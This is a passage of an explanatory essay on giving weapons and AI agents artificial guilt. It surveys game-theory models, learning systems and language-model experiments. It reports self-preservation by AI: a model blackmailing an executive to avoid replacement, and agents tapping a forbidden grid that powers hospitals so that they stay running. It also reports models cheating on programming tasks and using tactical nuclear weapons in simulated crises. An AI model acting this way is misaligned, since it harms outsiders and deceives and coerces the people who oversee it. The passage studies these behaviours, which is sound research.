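Sharkey warns that people could use the idea of an artificial conscience to shift responsibility for civilian deaths from the chain of command to the weapons. Some evidence suggests that people are willing to blame machines. Cogley describes an experiment in which participants had to find seven objects while a robot called Robovie kept score. The game was easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% held the robot at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine. Experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, but 71% of participants thought it was acting on its own.

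Zwald and colleagues' finding that people blame a human operator less when the machine is more autonomous supports the same conclusion. Robovie never admitted a mistake, so the experiment with it cannot show whether signs of guilt would make people blame a robot more. But such signs would make it easy for a spokesperson to say that the robot had recognised its error and laid down its weapons, without mentioning the person who sent it.

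Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that we should look for responsibility only among humans. He notes that this is already hard with remotely piloted drones, because one person may authorise a strike, another fire the missile and a third guide it to the target. In his view, the lack of openness about drone strikes is a political choice and does not follow from the technology. A government that wanted to avoid blame could use a guilty robot as another excuse.

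The same program could also make it harder for commanders to escape blame. Its records could show when a robot caused unexpected harm, which weapons it lost the use of and who restored them. A commander who then sent the robot to attack again could not claim to have had no warning. Whether the program protects or exposes commanders depends mostly on whether independent investigators can see those records. Calling them an incident log would make it clearer that the people in charge still have to explain what happened.

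### If the guilt were real

If engineers could build a robot that really suffered from guilt, Sparrow's objection about punishment would be much weaker, but he thinks the robot would then be a moral person. "Our machines would have become our soldiers," he writes, and we should care about their deaths as much as those of human soldiers. The main reason for sending robots in place of people would disappear. LaGrandeur adds that extreme guilt can make people destroy themselves, and asks whether machines that felt guilt might do the same.

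Cogley thinks engineers could probably keep a guilty robot from suffering by leaving out the mechanisms that produce pain. People can sometimes sense pain without finding it unpleasant, which suggests to him that a machine could also register damage or error without suffering. He adds that we have a duty to find out whether the robots we build can suffer, rather than assume they cannot.

There is no good reason to make a robot suffer if it can correct its mistakes without suffering. If it cannot, its builders would be creating a conscript that had no choice about the war, or even about having a conscience. They might argue that human soldiers already suffer from what they do in war, and that a few robots could spare many people that pain. But they would also have to show that remotely piloted drones, or unfeeling robots with a good cut-off, could not do the same work. A public that grieved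 for its robots might become more reluctant to go to war, but a government could instead make it harder for leaders to start one, which would have the same effect without creating anything that suffers.

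## Later tests of guilt in artificial agents

Later researchers have compared artificial agents with and without guilt, which Arkin's simulation did not do. The agents were players in mathematical games, learning software and language models, rather than weapons.

### Guilt in a repeated game

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when players copy others who are doing well. In 2017 Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues used it to ask whether guilt could survive among players who care only about their own score. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han extended the 2017 model in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (2023).

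The players are simple programs that meet in pairs for ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. In any single round, defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But two players who always defect finish with 0 points, while two who always cooperate finish with 10 each.

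Guilt in this model is a counter that rises by one each time a player does something it treats as wrong. When the counter reaches the player's threshold, the player gives up some of its payoff to lower it, either by apologising or by punishing itself, and may also start to cooperate. Cimpeanu and colleagues studied only the two extreme types of player, those that never reach their threshold and those that reach it the first time they defect.

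They also distinguished two kinds of guilt. A player with non-social guilt loses some of its payoff whenever it defects, whatever its partner is like. A player with social guilt does not lose any for guilt if its partner has also defected and shows no guilt about it. Social guilt therefore requires watching the partner, which also reduces the player's payoff.

The table gives the totals for some pairs of players if a player loses 2 points for guilt and 0.1 points a round for watching until the player reforms. Both kinds of guilty player defect in the first round and cooperate once they have taken the guilt penalty. An "unfeeling defector" always defects and never takes the penalty.

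| First player | Second player | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling defector | Unfeeling defector | 0 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt | Unfeeling defector | −11 | 18 |
| Social guilt | Unfeeling defector | −1 | 0 |
| Social guilt | Social guilt | 6.9 | 6.9 |

In the second row, the guilty player gets nothing in the first round, loses 2 points to guilt, and loses another 9 by cooperating with a partner that keeps defecting. Social guilt prevents this because the player never switches to cooperating with a partner that shows no guilt.

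When any of 100 players could meet any other, non-social guilt died out. Social guilt survived if watching others took few points, and did best when guilt took away about 1 point, the same as cooperating. If guilt takes away less than that, players that feel guilty but keep defecting do better than those that reform. If it takes away much more, players that always cooperate do better, because they never lose points to guilt. Defectors that feel no guilt then exploit those cooperators and take over.

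The results changed when players could meet only their neighbours. On a square grid of 900 players, each with four neighbours, social guilt dominated for guilt costs from about 1 to 8, provided that watching cost little or nothing. Non-social guilt also survived in some conditions. It became common in networks where a few players had many connections, as long as cooperation brought a large enough benefit. In these networks, cooperative players form clusters that shield guilty players from the defectors who would exploit them.

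These models help explain why guilt might have evolved, but they offer little support for putting it in a weapon. Guilt benefits a player in the game because a partner can return the cooperation in the next round, but a civilian killed by a bomb cannot. A manufacturer also does not need guilt to spread by imitation, since it can install any rule, including one that never defects.

Social guilt, the more successful kind, would be dangerous in a weapon. A robot with social guilt would stop restraining itself once it met an enemy that killed civilians without remorse, but the law of war protects civilians whatever their own side does. A weapon would need non-social guilt, which died out when any agent could meet any other. Arkin's adaptor already works that way, because its guilt total rises regardless of how the enemy behaves.

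### Guilt that a robot learns

A program can also learn from a penalty that represents guilt. In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions and gradually prefers those that earn a higher numerical reward. A designer can lower the reward when an action lets another player down, as in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The size of this penalty is usually a guess, like the weights in Arkin's program. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) instead derived it from published research on guilt in the human brain. With that penalty, the software's choices in a lottery game were closer to those people make when their decisions affect someone else.

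This approach could answer part of the objection that guilt comes too late. A robot trained in simulation could make its first mistakes on simulated civilians and enter combat already inclined to avoid repeating them. But imitating ordinary people is a doubtful goal for a weapon, since Arkin's main argument for robots was that people often behave badly in war. The training would also need a simulation that resembled the places where the robot later fought.

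Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, go further and argue that a robot's guilt should grow out of its own experience. They start by giving the robot its own needs, regulated by simulated hormones, so that some things are good or bad for it. The robot then learns from the people around it. If it sees one person hit another and the victim cries out, it lowers the value it gives to hitting, just as it would if it had hit someone itself.

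The robot must also work out who caused the harm, predict the effects of its own actions, and infer other people's goals. Balkenius and colleagues think that a robot with these abilities could feel guilt, shame and compassion. They distrust rules written by programmers, because a robot may be unable to recognise the situations the rules describe. They argue that a robot that has learned from situations it has perceived for itself will be able to detect them again.

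Their paper is a proposal, and they did not build or test the complete robot. They acknowledge that it would struggle with wrongs that have no visible victim, such as flying a flag upside down in a community that considers this an insult. They also note that the robot would learn its values from the people around it, who may not be good models.

Both limits are serious for a weapon. A robot that drops a bomb from thousands of feet may never see or hear the people below, so it would miss the reactions it was supposed to learn from. If it learned among soldiers instead, it might learn from troops like those in the Iraq survey, many of whom did not agree that civilians deserved respect. Nobody could let it learn about killing by trial and error on real people, either.

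### Moral emotions in games and pill sorting

In a later non-military project funded by the US National Science Foundation, Arkin and colleagues planned to give a robot several ethical theories. These were utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest good; Kant's theory, which forbids some acts whatever their results; and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, in which a more important duty can outweigh a lesser one. When the theories recommended different actions, moral emotions would determine which theory the robot followed.

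They chose two situations that might tempt a robot to deceive someone. In one, a robot playing a game with a child could lose on purpose if the child seemed upset. In the other, a robot teaching an old person to sort pills could use deception to reduce their frustration, though that might make a dangerous mistake more likely. They planned to record what people did in the same situations, and then compare a robot that used several theories with robots that used only one.

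The robot calculated empathy with the formula Arkin had used for guilt, a(β − θ), but two of the symbols had new meanings. β now measured how strongly a situation called for empathy, and a reflected how necessary an empathic response was. The formula itself is therefore no more a model of guilt than of empathy. Whether its output resembles one emotion or the other depends on the inputs designers choose and how the robot uses the output.

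The 2019 paper presented a design and a set of questions, but the researchers had not yet run the experiments, so it provides no evidence that moral emotions improve a robot's choices. Guilt also had a different role in the paper, because the researchers wanted to focus first on positive emotions such as empathy and to reduce the guilt, shame and frustration that people might feel when dealing with a robot.

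### Emotion patterns inside language models

A language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, so it learns a great deal about how people behave when they are happy, frightened or ashamed. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of this knowledge inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, including "guilty", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters feeling that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted the pattern typical of each emotion.

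The pattern for guilt made the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience" and "shame". The pattern also became active when the model read a message from someone who had gone to a party and forgotten their mother's birthday. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states "functional emotions" because the states affect what the model does. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

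To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them. In one test, the model worked as an email assistant at an invented company. It learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that an early version of the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening desperation raised that rate and strengthening calm lowered it. Weakening nervousness also raised it, as if the model had become less hesitant. A moderate increase in anger led to more blackmail too, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

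This is good evidence that emotion-like states can change harmful behaviour in a language model. However, Anthropic's account gives results for desperation, calm, anger and nervousness but not for guilt, and it would be risky to guess guilt's effect from the others. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which strengthening positive emotions increased destructive actions and strengthening negative ones reduced them. Guilt might also make a model more careful, since it is a negative emotion, but desperation is negative too, and it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail people and cheat on programming tasks.

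Peiris doubts that the patterns are about emotions. People use emotional words to describe situations, so a pattern labelled "desperate" may represent a situation where options are running out. In the tests of Mythos Preview, "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, both made the model stop and think. Peiris suggests that each may have put the model into a context that calls for care. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) also gives grounds for doubt, finding that the patterns change a model's output but do not reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in living creatures.

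This dispute would matter for a weapon controlled by a language model. Peiris cites simulated crises in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. If a model escalates because most stories about such crises end that way, making it calmer or guiltier might change its tone but not its decisions.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the patterns mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing and do not keep a lasting record of its mood. A model might show a strong guilt pattern while describing a strike that killed civilians and lose it when the conversation turned to the next target. Arkin's running total is much cruder, but it lasts for the whole mission.

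### Whether an apology predicts better behaviour

Language models readily apologise. To study what they do next, *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told four recent models that they had just played a round against a copy of themselves, and gave them the result. Each model decided whether to apologise and chose a reason, such as remorse or repairing trust. It then saw whether the other player had apologised and made its next move. The table shows how often the models then cooperated.

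| Model (% cooperating next) | Had betrayed its partner, apologised | Both had defected, apologised | Both had defected, no apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 79 | 51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 100 | Almost always apologised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 99 | Almost always apologised |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 49 | 94 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini reliably cooperated after apologising, but they apologised so regularly after defecting that it is unclear whether they would have cooperated anyway. Claude cooperated more often when it had apologised. After betraying its partner, for example, it cooperated only 41% of the time without an apology. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it had apologised. It also apologised when its partner had betrayed it, and in all 30 of those games where it knew nothing about earlier rounds, both players apologised and then defected.

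In a second experiment, a model could back up its apology by taking over some of the other player's penalty. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after a betrayal, mutual cooperation followed, but not when Claude and Mistral did. So even an apology backed up in this way did not always predict better behaviour.

The experimenters did not control when the models apologised, so these figures cannot show that apologising changed the models' behaviour. The experimenters had also made up the earlier round, so the models were apologising for betrayals they had not chosen. Still, the results are a reason not to trust a machine's expressions of remorse. A commander deciding whether to rearm a robot should look at how it behaved after earlier mistakes and give little weight to its statements about them.

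### A guilt program in a game with outside victims

Of these tests, the one in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) is closest to the problem of a weapon. Four copies of a language model had to keep themselves powered for 13 turns. They could draw from a small shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, and the instructions warned that the grid supplied human hospitals and homes. The people who lost power were not players, so unlike the partners in a prisoner's dilemma, they could not retaliate or cooperate.

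The researchers added a guilt value that rose by ten points whenever an agent tapped the grid and fell by one point each turn. While the value was high, the agent's next prompt included the statement that it felt "a strong sense of guilt" and an impulse to put things right. A second value, for satisfaction, rose when agents shared power or met at a discussion table. The researchers tried this on two of the worst-behaved models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. The table gives the four agents' combined number of taps per game, averaged over ten games for each version.

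| Version | Gemini, power scarce | Gemini, power plentiful | Qwen, power scarce | Qwen, power plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt or satisfaction | 36.0 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 19.7 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 4.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Guilt, satisfaction and memory | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Written instructions only | 8.5 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 1.8 |

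When power was scarce, guilt cut Gemini's use of the grid by about three quarters, even without the satisfaction value. Adding a written memory of each offence reduced that use further.

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that their system works better than simply telling a model how it should feel. The last row, where the standing instructions told the agents from the start that tapping the grid would make them feel guilty, only partly supports this. When power was scarce, these instructions worked much less well than the guilt and satisfaction values for Qwen, but about as well for Gemini. When power was plentiful, the instructions worked better for both models than those values did without memory. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding a model that it has done wrong. A plain reminder that never mentions guilt might do the same, but the researchers did not test one.

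The agents' reasoning also shows two ways guilt can fail. Some of those with standing instructions expected to feel guilty, accepted this, and planned to tap the grid now and make amends later. And when agents with the guilt value tried to make amends, they offered power to one another. The hospitals got nothing back, and the rules of the game gave the agents no way to return the power they had taken.

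Guilt also came after the first offence, as it does in Arkin's program. When power was scarce, the four Gemini agents still tapped the grid about twice each. Without any guilt program, four agents running another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, together averaged less than one tap per game. Fewer than half of them survived when power was scarce, although all four could have lived by sharing the battery equally. For a weapon, failing to protect itself would usually be better than harming others, since one of Arkin's reasons for using robots was that they do not need to protect themselves. A developer might therefore save more lives by choosing a model that rarely causes harm than by adding guilt to one that often does.

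The experiment supports the modest claim that a guilt-like signal can reduce repeated harm to outsiders. But it used small or older models, and the moral problem was unusually easy because one action was always wrong, the models were told so, and the software recorded every offence. An armed robot could not rely on any of these conditions. A fairer test for a weapon would hide some of the deaths from the robot and compare guilt with a simple cut-off on the same missions.
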